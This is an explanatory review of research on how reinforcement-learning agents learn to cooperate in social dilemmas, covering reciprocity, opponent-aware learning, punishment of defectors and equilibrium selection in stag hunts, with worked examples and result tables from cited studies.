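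Agents can also learn to cooperate when they learn at different speeds. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who each played everyone else and then adjusted p and q simultaneously. When they all learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When some learned up to 39 times as fast as others, with the same average speed, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, which almost always cooperates after the other player cooperates and does so about half the time after a defection.

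Fast learners soon give up on cooperation, but slow learners who began with a high p have hardly changed by the time most others defect. From then on, the slow learners rarely meet a partner who cooperates, so learning lowers their q but barely changes their p. Enough of them keep a large gap between p and q to make cooperation worthwhile again.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by changing the learning speeds once forgiveness had collapsed, and found that the outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived. A population that had learned at varied speeds until then still reached cooperation when all its members switched to the same low speed, while one that had learned at a single speed still ended in defection when its members switched to varied speeds.

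It is less clear why equal speeds were enough when players changed partners but not when everyone played everyone. Players who learn from one random partner at a time face more randomness, and Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random disturbances also led a population with equal speeds to cooperate. But chance cannot be the whole explanation, because McAvoy and colleagues saw the same rise in payoffs in a model of an infinite population that tracks only the average direction of learning. The two studies also used different payoffs and starting strategies. Random disturbances did not keep an isolated pair of learners from ending in mutual defection.

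### Giving one agent the right reactions

A designer who controls one of the agents can give its partner a reason to cooperate. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, by McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, shows that if one player sticks to tit-for-tat in a long game, both players earn the same on average whatever the other one does. A selfish partner can then raise its own payoff only by raising both, and it quickly learns to cooperate. Against most other fixed strategies, the partner does best by always defecting. The paper also proposes an algorithm that lets an agent find a strategy that enforces equal payoffs through experience alone.

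Changing the aim of one learner can have a similar effect. In the study with 100,000 pairs, McAvoy and colleagues also tested a learner that tries to raise the pair's total payoff when both earn about the same and to reduce the difference when they do not. If both players start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so this learner begins to cooperate occasionally at its own expense. Once it cooperates more often after its partner has cooperated, the selfish partner has a reason to cooperate too. Most pairs with one such learner ended in mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, however, even two such learners could get stuck hunting hare, because neither could raise the total by changing its behavior alone.

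An agent in a simulated world cannot just copy its partner's last move, because no single move amounts to defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, instead judges the partner by how much the partner gains. They tested it in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small board where coins of two colours appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

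Before meeting its partner, the agent trains against a copy of itself (self-play) in two ways. When each copy seeks its own reward, both learn to grab every coin. When each copy receives the sum of both rewards, they learn to pick up only coins of their own colour. The agent keeps both the selfish policy and the cooperative one.

The agent starts the real game with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times from that move and from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward estimates what the partner gained by deviating, and the agent adds it to a running debit.

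Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to its selfish policy. It runs more simulations to estimate how many turns of selfish play would reduce the partner's reward by more than a chosen multiple of the partner's gains. After that many turns, it resets the debit to zero and cooperates again.

In the game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, a partner gains 1 point by defecting. During the punishment both players defect, so the partner gets 0 a round instead of 1. At a delta of 0.8, the partner loses 1 point over one round of punishment and 1.8 over two, valued from the start of the punishment. An agent that punishes until the loss exceeds 1.5 times the gain therefore defects for two rounds.

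The method worked well in Coins.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish agent | Selfish agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 32 |

An agent paired with approximate tit-for-tat earned 65 by cooperating but only 32 by grabbing every coin. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against approximate tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate, while one trained against an agent that always cooperated learned to exploit that agent.

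They also tested an agent that became permanently selfish as soon as its partner made a different move from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. It scored only 2 with a copy of itself, no better than the selfish agent. Learned policies are approximate, and two agents may cooperate in slightly different ways, so an agent that punishes every unexpected move soon punishes a cooperator.

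Approximate tit-for-tat shows that reciprocity can work in a complicated game, but the agent does not learn to reciprocate. The designers build in the rule for switching between policies and define cooperation as whatever maximises the total payoff. The method also assumes that all ways of cooperating are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. Otherwise, the agents must first agree on how to cooperate. A persistent defector can also exploit the agent a little each time the agent returns to cooperating.

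### Taking the partner's learning into account

A learner could develop a gap by itself if it predicted how the gap would affect its partner. This is the idea behind learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's next policy update. It then adjusts its own policy to do well against the updated partner, accounting for how its behavior affects that update.

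Suppose the partner currently cooperates half of the time whatever happens. A player could do the same, or it could reciprocate with p at 0.9 and q at 0.1. Both policies earn 0.5 points a round on average, so an independent learner won't favor either. But after one learning step of the size used in the first table, the partner will cooperate 45% of the time with the unconditional player, which will then earn 0.40 points a round, and 53% of the time with the reciprocating player, which will earn 0.54. A player that looks one step ahead will therefore choose to reciprocate.

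Foerster and colleagues reported that two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, whereas independent learners did not. But a LOLA agent has to know or assume how its partner learns. If two LOLA agents each assume that the other is an independent learner, both base their predictions on a false assumption, because each is also anticipating how the other will learn.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, get selfish agents to cooperate without building in any such assumption. Their agents play 100 rounds of the game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. Each agent is a sequence model, a neural network that bases every move on the whole history of the game so far, so it can adapt to its partner during a game without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. An agent plays half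 of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen reactions to the last round, and it has to work out from the moves which kind of partner it has.

Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues attribute this to extortion, in which a player makes cooperation its partner's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gains. For example, a player with p at 0.7 and q at 0 earns 1.3 points a round against a partner that always cooperates, while the partner earns 0.4. The partner would earn nothing by always defecting, so it does best to cooperate.

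The explanation was tested in three stages. First, an agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and switch to the best reply within a single game. Next, a new agent trained against the first, whose weights were now frozen, and learned to extort it. Extortion worked because an agent that always looks for the best reply will give in to a partner that makes cooperation the best reply. Finally, when two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then, as training reinforced the change, from one game to the next.

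The reciprocity condition helps explain why this works. Two untrained learners defect because neither has a reason to develop a gap, and the chance to extort an adaptable partner gives them that reason. The extortioner in the example has a gap of 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5, so when two such players meet, each gains by cooperating more.

Two further experiments support this account. Agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, and also when the agents received a description of their partner at the start of each game instead of having to work out what it was like. Agents are open to extortion because they need to adapt during a game, and both changes remove that need.

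The evidence for the last stage is weaker. With A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defecting. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might learn to defect in the last rounds, and defection could then spread back to earlier rounds.

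### What changes with more than two players

All of these results come from two-player games. Even in the populations of 1,000 and 2,500, members play in pairs, so a player who answers a defection by defecting hurts only the original defector.

In the four-player public goods game, giving 20 tokens costs a player 12, and each gift from another player brings it 8. Suppose each player's chance of giving rises by the same amount for every other player who gave in the last round. That amount is at most a third, since gifts from all three others can at most raise the chance from 0 to 100%. A single gift can therefore bring the giver at most 8 more tokens, on average, from its three partners in the next round. At a delta of 0.8, those tokens are worth 6.4, which is less than the 12 the gift cost.

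Giving can still be worthwhile, because the partners also respond to each other's gifts in later rounds. But this is enough only if each player's chance of giving rises by about 94 percentage points between the two extremes, compared with 62.5 in the two-player game. With five players and the same multiplier, it would have to rise by more than 100 points, so no rule of this kind makes giving worthwhile.

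Players could react more sharply by giving only if everyone else gave, but learners in a large group would hardly ever be rewarded for following this rule. If ten untrained players each give half the time, any one of them will see the other nine all give in only 1 round out of 512.

The two-player remedies are also harder to apply in larger groups. Approximate tit-for-tat would hurt cooperators along with the defector, unless the agents could punish the defector separately, such as with a fine. A LOLA agent would have to predict how several partners learn at once.

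### Whether cooperation lasts

Agents that have learned to cooperate may stop if something disturbs them or if they just keep learning. Generous tit-for-tat is vulnerable to disturbance because its gap is exactly at the threshold, so a partner earns the same whatever it does. If players become slightly more forgiving, the gap falls below the threshold and a partner earns more by defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed cooperative populations in 500 simulations per population type. Populations with varied learning speeds always recovered, again because of their slow learners, while those with a single speed never did.

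Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied what further training does to pairs of agents that already cooperate in *After Cooperation Is Learned*. Many reinforcement learners have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The two often share some layers of a neural network, so training that corrects the critic's predictions can also change the agent's behavior.

Hao and colleagues compared three versions of the same cooperative agents. In the first, training the critic could change the shared layers. In the second, they kept the critic but stopped its training from changing those layers. In the third, they removed the critic. They also multiplied all rewards during training by a constant between 0.25 and 4. This scaling doesn't change the dilemma or the delta that cooperation requires, but it can change how the network learns. They counted cooperation as lost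 when the agents failed five checks in a row.

In one of the two games, each agent is better at producing one of two goods, and both agents gain if they specialise and trade. The results below are for agents trained with Adam, an optimizer that turns errors into changes to the network.

| Runs that lost cooperation | Rewards × 0.25 | Rewards × 1 | Rewards × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic can change the shared layers | 2 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
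| Critic cannot change them | 3 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| No critic | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Agents stopped cooperating in half of the runs with an ordinary shared network, even though the rewards had not changed. The margin by which cooperation was the better choice did not explain this, since the agents were sensitive to the size of the rewards whether that margin was wide or narrow.

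The other game is a small version of Cleanup, in which agents give up apple-harvesting time to clean a polluted river. With a simpler optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, 11 of 20 runs lost cooperation when the critic could change the shared layers and rewards were four times as large. No other combination of agent and reward size led to a confirmed loss of cooperation.

But blocking the critic's influence does not always prevent the loss of cooperation. When Hao and colleagues swapped the optimizers, agents kept cooperating in every run of the trading game but stopped in every run of the Cleanup game, including those without a critic. The Cleanup agents had learned to cooperate by imitating a scripted teacher, so these runs do not show how durable cooperation is when selfish learners discover it themselves. They do show that the way agents are trained can make them stop cooperating even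 if the game still rewards cooperation.

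## Can agents learn to punish defectors?

A fine can target one defector without harming the cooperators, so it suits groups better than tit-for-tat. But agents that start with random policies have to learn how to use fines. A punisher has to distinguish defections from other moves and learn that giving up reward to fine another agent now can earn it more later, once that agent has learned to cooperate. The fined agent has to learn which of its moves led to the fine.

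Each of these lessons is hard to learn before the others. Suppose that in the four-player public goods game, a player can pay 2 tokens to take 6 from another. A player gains 12 tokens by defecting but loses 18 if the other three all fine it. Fines can therefore make giving the better move, but only if each of the others is at least 67 percentage points more likely to fine a defector than a giver. Untrained learners fine both equally often, so their targets don't learn to give and the punishers see no benefit.

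### Why current reward discourages punishment

Now suppose the players can already recognize defection and fine only defectors. Each player learns a probability of giving and a probability of fining a defector, adjusting both in small steps in proportion to how much each change would raise its own reward in the current round. All four start by giving half the time.

| Chance of fining a defector at the start | What happens to giving | Where the group ends up |
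|---|---|---|
| 50% | Falls from the first step | Nobody gives and nobody fines |
| 90% | Rises to about 71%, then falls | Nobody gives and nobody fines |
| 100% | Rises to 100% | Everyone gives and would fine 83% of defectors |

The players learn to give as long as the others fine more than two thirds of defections. But imposing a fine costs a player 2 tokens and earns nothing in the same round, so the players also learn to fine less with every defection. In the middle row, they stop fining before they have all learned to give. The group reaches full giving only if its members start out fining more than about 96% of defections, which no untrained learner does.

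Giving weight to later rounds does not solve this by itself. As with reciprocity, the benefit comes only after the target has updated its policy, and an independent learner cannot connect that change to the fines it gave up reward to impose.

### Predicting how the target will change

An agent can learn to punish defectors if its designers give it a forecast of how others will respond. *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2008) tested this in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, followed by a stage in which agents could give up some of their reward to punish defectors. Agents that followed only their current reward stopped punishing, and then they all defected.

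A foresighted agent estimates how often the agent it monitors cooperates and compares this with its estimate from ten rounds earlier. It assumes that the trend will continue and credits each of its possible moves with a share of the trend based on how often it made that move. Suppose the monitored agent's cooperation rose from 50% to 60% while the foresighted agent punished in eight of the ten rounds. The foresighted agent then predicts that cooperation will reach 60.8% if it punishes again and 60.2% if it does not. It becomes more likely to punish if the extra cooperation is worth more than the cost of punishing.

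This forecast is crude because it doesn't separate the effect of punishment from other influences on cooperation. An agent that punishes most of the time will attribute most of any rise or fall in cooperation to punishment, whatever the actual cause.

It was still good enough to sustain cooperation. With each agent able to punish only one other, groups of up to 20 came close to full cooperation. Cooperation declined slowly in larger groups but was still high with 256 agents, the most the computer's memory could hold. When each of the 256 could punish up to ten others, they cooperated fully, but they took longer to learn to do so and cooperation fell further at first.

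The agents received no reward for punishing, so the decision did come from their own expected reward. However, 't Hoen and colleagues made the decision easy. The agents could punish only defectors, and a 20% chance of punishment was enough to make cooperation the better choice. Punishing took 0.1 points from the punisher, a tenth of what each agent earned under full cooperation in a group of four and about 0.3% of what each earned in a group of 256. When punishment took too many points from the punisher or too few from the defector, the agents ignored it. All the agents used the same algorithm, so the results do not show how the forecast would work with other kinds of learners.

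### Keeping rivals away from a shared resource

Independent learners can learn to use a sanction without any forecast if using it benefits them directly. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) trains agents that share a resource and learn only from their own rewards. They collect apples and can fire a beam at rivals, as in Leibo's two-agent world. Apples regrow faster when more are left nearby, and none grow back if the agents pick them all. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 12 agents, in which a hit puts the target out of action for 25 steps.

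Aiming and firing take time, but each rival an agent removes leaves it more apples to collect. An agent can keep a rival out permanently by hitting it every 25 steps. The agent benefits even if the target learns nothing, which avoids the hardest part of learning to punish.

The target also does not have to be a defector, since removing a careful harvester frees up apples just as removing a greedy one does. With fewer agents picking, the resource can recover more easily. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error can sometimes be enough for a group to use a common resource well, but they also found more inequality where it was easier to exclude others, such as in places with natural boundaries. These agents learned to control access to a resource, which is different from learning to enforce cooperation.

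### Giving agents a reason to punish or pay

Designers can also change agents' rewards. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues made agents averse to inequality. Each agent's reward falls by α times the amount by which the agent is behind another, which works like envy, and by β times the amount by which it is ahead, which works like guilt.

Envy can make punishment immediately rewarding. If an agent spends 1 token to take 3 from a partner who is far ahead, the gap shrinks by 2. With the envy weight α at 5, the smaller gap adds 10 to the agent's reward, which outweighs the 1 token spent even if the partner never changes its behavior.

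In a group, this motive does not necessarily remove the second-order problem. Suppose one of the four players defects, and one giver pays for a fine while the other two do not. The punisher is now 2 tokens closer to the defector but 1 token behind each of the other givers. If it adds up all the gaps, it is as envious as before and has lost a token. But if at least one other giver also pays for a fine, the punisher gains more in reduced envy than it spends, so punishing resembles a stag hunt.

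Without a way to punish defectors, the agents depend on guilt to sustain cooperation. Altmann and colleagues tested inequity aversion in a prisoner's dilemma where both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. They set the weight on envy, α, at 5 and the weight on guilt, β, at 0.05. A lone defector then loses only 0.15 points to guilt, so it still does better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. Envy lowers the exploited partner's −3 to −18, which makes cooperating even riskier. Unsurprisingly, the agents failed to cooperate. This is weak evidence against inequity aversion, because guilt would have outweighed the temptation to defect if β had been above a third.

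Yang and colleagues (2020) let agents learn to reward one another instead of giving them a new motive. In their method, learning to incentivize other learning agents (LIO), each agent learns a second function that sets the rewards it gives others for their moves. The agent adjusts these rewards according to how they affect the others' learning and how that learning affects its own reward. Of the designs reviewed here, LIO agents and the foresighted agents come closest to learning to use a sanction for its later benefits, though LIO's sanction is a reward instead of a penalty.

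The right size for the incentive is hard to set. In the prisoner's dilemma that Altmann and colleagues used, a player gains 1 point by defecting whatever its partner does, so it needs to receive over 1 point more for cooperating than for defecting. If all the rewards in the game double, this difference has to exceed 2 points. LIO agents cooperated under the original rewards but did worse when the size of the rewards changed, even though the dilemma was the same. Such changes did not make them do worse in a four-player version of Coins, but did in the three other games.

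### Paying agents for each fine

Punishment is much easier to learn if the punisher profits immediately. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), the punisher receives whatever the target loses. Up to 128 independent learners play a public goods game in which each can contribute 1 unit and the total is doubled. In every round, each agent also meets a random partner. Before seeing the partner's move, it names the move it wants to penalise, and it collects the penalty if the partner makes that move.

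In groups of 32, 64 and 128 with penalties, over 90% of the agents ended up cooperating. Groups without penalties did not sustain cooperation. In a separate test with 16 agents, those that could penalise others earned more than those that could not, regardless of how many there were of each. The design removes the second-order problem by making punishment profitable.

But agents can also profit by penalising cooperators. Schmid and colleagues recorded what 64 agents did when the penalty was 160 points, about 165 times what a defector saves by not contributing. Around 50 cooperated and penalised defection. The other 14 or so penalised cooperation, though most of them also cooperated. Cooperating was still the safer choice, because many more agents penalised defection than cooperation.

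With about 60 of the 64 cooperating, however, an agent would collect an average of about 150 points a round by penalising cooperation and only about 10 by penalising defection. If the 50 agents had switched to penalising cooperation, they would have destroyed the incentive to cooperate. They may have stuck to penalising defection because they had almost stopped trying other moves. Schmid and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their two-player games, where agents settled on cooperation even though a separate analysis found no stable equilibrium.

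Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, varied whether punishment was profitable. Five agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Depending on the experiment, after each round they could punish their partner (direct punishment), a member of another pair (third-party punishment), or both. When an agent punished another, the punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher received either 7 points, for a net loss of 3, or 12 points, for a net gain of 2.

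Every type of population learned to punish and largely cooperated when punishing brought a net gain, but none did when it brought a net loss, even if agents could choose partners by a public reputation that rose when they punished a defector. In theory, a good reputation could have made up for the loss by attracting better partners. But even in the populations that did learn to punish, agents mostly chose partners who cooperated and did not prefer punishers in general.

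These agents learned whom to punish from their own rewards, but the environment's rules already set which punishments earned a reward. Even so, agents with direct punishment often punished cooperators at first, which discouraged cooperation. From about episode 140 they increasingly targeted defectors, and cooperation began rising quickly around episode 350. Agents with third-party punishment made fewer such mistakes early on and reached a higher level of cooperation, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators.

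Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned the least in total, because they had twice as many chances to waste points on punishing cooperators. Those that used only direct punishment earned the most, despite cooperating less.

### Building in the decision to punish

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent learns to recognise defections, and a fixed rule determines when and how hard the agent punishes. The agents therefore do not have to discover that punishment is worthwhile.

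To recognise defections, an agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's moves would most reduce its own reward. The network assigns a probability to each possible move, and a move counts as a defection if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible moves, or 25% when there are four. The designers freeze this network before the agents learn to play.

The fine grows with the probability that the network assigns to the move. In a public goods game, the agents gave the full fine for contributing nothing, 79% of it for contributing 0.1, 70% for contributing 0.2, and no fine for contributing everything. They learned this scale without anyone labelling the moves. But the network detects harm to the agent, which is not always defection. For example, if a rival took a resource that both were entitled to use, an agent might count that as defection.

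An agent's chance of punishing depends on whether earlier punishment worked. The agent always punishes at first, then checks over successive periods whether the target defects less. If punishment has failed in four of the ten periods so far, the agent punishes the next defection with 60% probability. This saves money on opponents who never change, but a defector who keeps defecting for long enough will eventually face almost no fines.

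Tang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated worlds with 2 to 12 agents, including Coins and a stag hunt. A fine reduced the punisher's reward by as much as the target's. They also tested two variants, one that replaced the defection detector with an untrained network and one that punished every defection it detected.

| Group reward | Full method | Untrained detector | Always punishes defection |
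|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (2 agents) | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow (4 agents) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt (4 agents) | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging (12 agents) | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came from recognising defections and reliably punishing them. The adaptive probability made little difference here because the targets soon learned to cooperate, but it reduced the punisher's losses against opponents programmed to keep defecting. These scores include only rewards from the worlds, not the fines or the punisher's losses from imposing them.

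Independent learners that could punish but had no such rule did not learn to punish effectively. Neither did agents with a separate punishment network, even though they were trained to increase the whole group's reward. Selfishness is therefore not the only obstacle, since agents trained to benefit the group must still learn which fines help.

Tang and colleagues also argue mathematically that their agents will learn to cooperate in a five-player public goods game. Each player can contribute 1 unit, and the total is tripled and shared equally, so a player gains 0.4 by keeping the unit. Fines of more than 0.1 from each of the other four players cancel this gain. The argument assumes that the others will punish, so it explains why defectors learn to contribute, but not whether anyone would learn to punish them. In simulations, fines of 0.3 or more always led to full cooperation, while fines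 of 0.2 did so only if they cost the punisher no more than 0.4.

DRIVE, a method by Altmann and colleagues, builds in even more of the decision. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. Both agents then adjust the rewards they learn from. In their prisoner's dilemma, a persistent defector reports 0 to a partner whose average is −3. The difference is −3, so the defector's reward falls to −3 and the partner's rises to 0.

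| Partner's move | Original reward for cooperating | Original reward for defecting | DRIVE reward for cooperating | DRIVE reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Defects | −3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and multiplying all rewards by the same amount does not change this. Altmann and colleagues made rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training in the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of Coins, and the apple-harvesting world with 12 agents. DRIVE agents kept cooperating throughout, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. A method with a fixed incentive of 1 did well while rewards stayed the same but usually failed when they changed.

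However, DRIVE agents never decide whether to sanction anyone. They follow a protocol that changes their rewards, and they have to report those rewards truthfully. A false reply could penalise a cooperator, and if everyone ignored the protocol, the original dilemma would return. DRIVE is a way to design cooperative agents, so its success is not evidence that agents can learn to punish.

### Does punishment fade when nobody defects?

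A group that has learned to punish may lose the habit once it is no longer needed. In the calculation at the start of this section, players who began by fining every defector reached full giving while still ready to fine 83% of defectors. If 2% of their gifts then fail by accident, each accident gives the others a chance to fine, from which they learn to fine less often. Their readiness to fine keeps falling, at about 1/25 of its initial rate, until it drops below the necessary two thirds and giving collapses too. This takes more than ten times as long as the group took to learn to give, so an experimenter who stopped soon after cooperation began would miss it.

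A neural network may also lose an unused response even when losing it doesn't increase reward, because training on common situations can change how the network behaves in rare ones. Hao and colleagues observed a related effect, in which critic training undid cooperation.

We cannot tell from the number of punishments whether this is happening, because that number falls when defections become rare, even if every agent would still punish the next one. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that punishments fell in all their populations that learned to cooperate. When agents had direct punishment but could not choose partners, the researchers also saw small cycles after episode 750, in which free-riding rose, punishment followed and cooperation recovered. These cycles suggest that the threat of punishment sometimes weakened, but that agents could still punish when defectors returned.

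Their agents had unusually good conditions for remembering how to punish, though. Each punishment network learned from a store of up to 524,288 past decisions. That is more than all five agents together would make in 2,000 episodes of direct punishment, so the network could keep learning from early defections until the end of training. The networks also kept making at least 20% of their punishment decisions at random, which gave them regular practice.

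't Hoen and colleagues provide more direct evidence by tracking each agent's probability of punishing a defector. In groups of four, this probability first rose higher than necessary, then fell as the agents avoided the loss in payoff from punishing. It settled at around 50% with nearly full cooperation, whatever the agents' initial probabilities. When the agents punished too little, cooperation dropped and their forecasts made punishment attractive again. These groups kept punishing, but they needed some renewed defection to do so, much like the groups in the metanorm simulations.

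The other experiments provide less evidence about whether the readiness to punish decays. Most of the 64 agents that Schmid and colleagues recorded kept penalising defection after defectors had become rare, but this may be because the agents had stopped exploring. In Tang and colleagues' method, the readiness to punish cannot fade from lack of use, because the detector is frozen and the rule counts a period with few defections as a success for punishment.

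None of these studies directly measured whether agents lose the ability to punish once defection stops. To test this, an experimenter could keep training a group long after it had stopped defecting, save copies of the agents at intervals, and let each copy face a programmed defector without further learning. If later copies punished less often, the skill would have faded.

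## How does a group settle on one of several equilibria?

Punishment can hold a group in a bad equilibrium as firmly as in a good one, so it cannot explain why a group plays one equilibrium and not another. Game theorists call the question of why a group plays a particular equilibrium the problem of equilibrium selection. The stag hunt is the simplest game for studying it, because everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria even in a single round, so cooperation is stable without punishment.

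In a 1988 book on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. Risk dominance concerns how safe a choice is when a player is unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric two-player game with two moves, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose move does better against a partner who is equally likely to make either move. In the stag hunt that Dafoe and colleagues use, the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. But hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is at least about 55% likely to hunt it too, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

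If both hunters start learning with more than the same 55% confidence that the other will hunt stag, both hunt stag, and each then has more reason to trust the other. If both start with less, they hunt hare and their trust declines. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are called its basin of attraction, and in a game like this the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin.

### Why large groups end up with the safe choice

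Suppose that joining a project pays a player 4 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise, while staying out always pays 2. Everyone does better if all join, whatever the size of the group. If each of the other N − 1 players joins with probability p, joining pays 4 × p^(N − 1) on average, so it is worthwhile only if

p ≥ 0.5^(1/(N − 1))

| Players | Lowest p at which joining is worthwhile | Chance that all the others join if each does so half the time |
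|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.003% |

In a group of eight, untrained agents that join half the time almost never experience the better outcome. An agent earns 0.03 on average by joining and 2 by staying out, so it learns to join less, which makes joining even less rewarding for the others. Even when all members join 90% of the time, joining earns only 1.91 on average, so they still learn to join less. If 2% of attempts to join fail by accident, the good equilibrium disappears in groups of more than 35, because joining is never worthwhile.

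People have the same difficulty, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In each round of their experiments, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, they each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents. As in the joining game, choosing 7 rather than 1 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else chooses 1.

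Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened.

| Who played together | Cost of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 people | 10 cents a unit | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same people | None | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| The same people | 10 cents a unit | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
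| Pairs that changed every round | 10 cents a unit | No clear trend |
| Fixed pairs | 10 cents a unit | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

The rounds with free effort suggest that people understood the payoffs. But even after seeing nearly everyone choose the highest effort, they fell to the lowest once effort had a cost again, and faster than they had the first time.

Crawford explains the effect of group size with a game whose payoffs are half those of the joining game. When people from a large population meet in random pairs, high effort is the better choice as long as fewer than half of them choose low effort, but when they all play together, one person choosing low effort is enough to make it the worse choice. In pairs, neither outcome is risk-dominant, which fits the lack of a trend among people who kept changing partners. Someone in a fixed pair can also accept a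 loss for a round or two to show the partner that high effort is safe, and Crawford thinks such forward-looking play was essential in fixed pairs.

Group size was only one cause. In another set of experiments, payoffs depended on the group's median effort and on how far a person was from it. One person has little effect on a median. Nearly all of the nine-person groups settled completely on their starting median, so effort neither fell to the lowest level nor rose. Researchers have since put groups of language models into similar games.

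Risk dominance also applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma if we consider only two strategies: always defecting, and cooperating until somebody defects. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learners, simple reinforcement learners that estimate the long-run reward of each move in each situation. In one version of the game, both players get 40 for cooperating and 25 for defecting, while a lone defector gets 50 and its partner 12. With a discount factor of 0.75, a player who is at least 27% sure that the partner is using the cooperative strategy should use it too, which makes cooperation risk-dominant. In this version, people cooperated about 60% of the time and Q-learners only 0.35%.

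With their standard settings, the Q-learners cooperated less than people in all twelve versions that Kasberger and colleagues tested, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Making the learners try many more random moves increased cooperation when both patience and the reward for cooperating were high, and they then cooperated slightly more than people in two versions. In most other versions it made them cooperate less. A favourable threshold is therefore not enough for learners of this kind, which have to discover the cooperative strategy while their partner is still experimenting. Some pairs learned to cooperate only when both had just defected, so they alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

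### Agents that value their partners' rewards

One way to make the better equilibrium easier to reach is to change what an agent learns from. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train an agent on a mixture of its own payoff and its partner's:

agent's reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

A selfish agent counts only its own reward (w = 0), and a fully prosocial agent weights its own and its partner's rewards equally (w = 0.5). Suppose that two agents who hunt a stag together get 2 each, an agent who forages gets 1, and an agent who hunts alone loses 2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will hunt. A prosocial agent needs to be only 37.5% sure, because foraging lowers its reward if its partner hunts alone.

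If two selfish agents each start out 50% sure that the other will hunt, both forage. If one of them is prosocial, it hunts at first. Each round, its selfish partner sees it hunt and grows more confident in it, while the prosocial agent sees its partner forage and grows less confident. If the partner's confidence passes 75% before the prosocial agent's drops below 37.5%, both end up hunting and get 2 each instead of 1. Otherwise both end up foraging. A designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, can therefore gain in the long run by making it prosocial if the partner learns quickly enough.

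Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either agent more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium. In their simulations of this game, having one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as having two, but neither guaranteed the better outcome. Two prosocial agents will still forage if each starts out less than 37.5% sure that the other will hunt stag.

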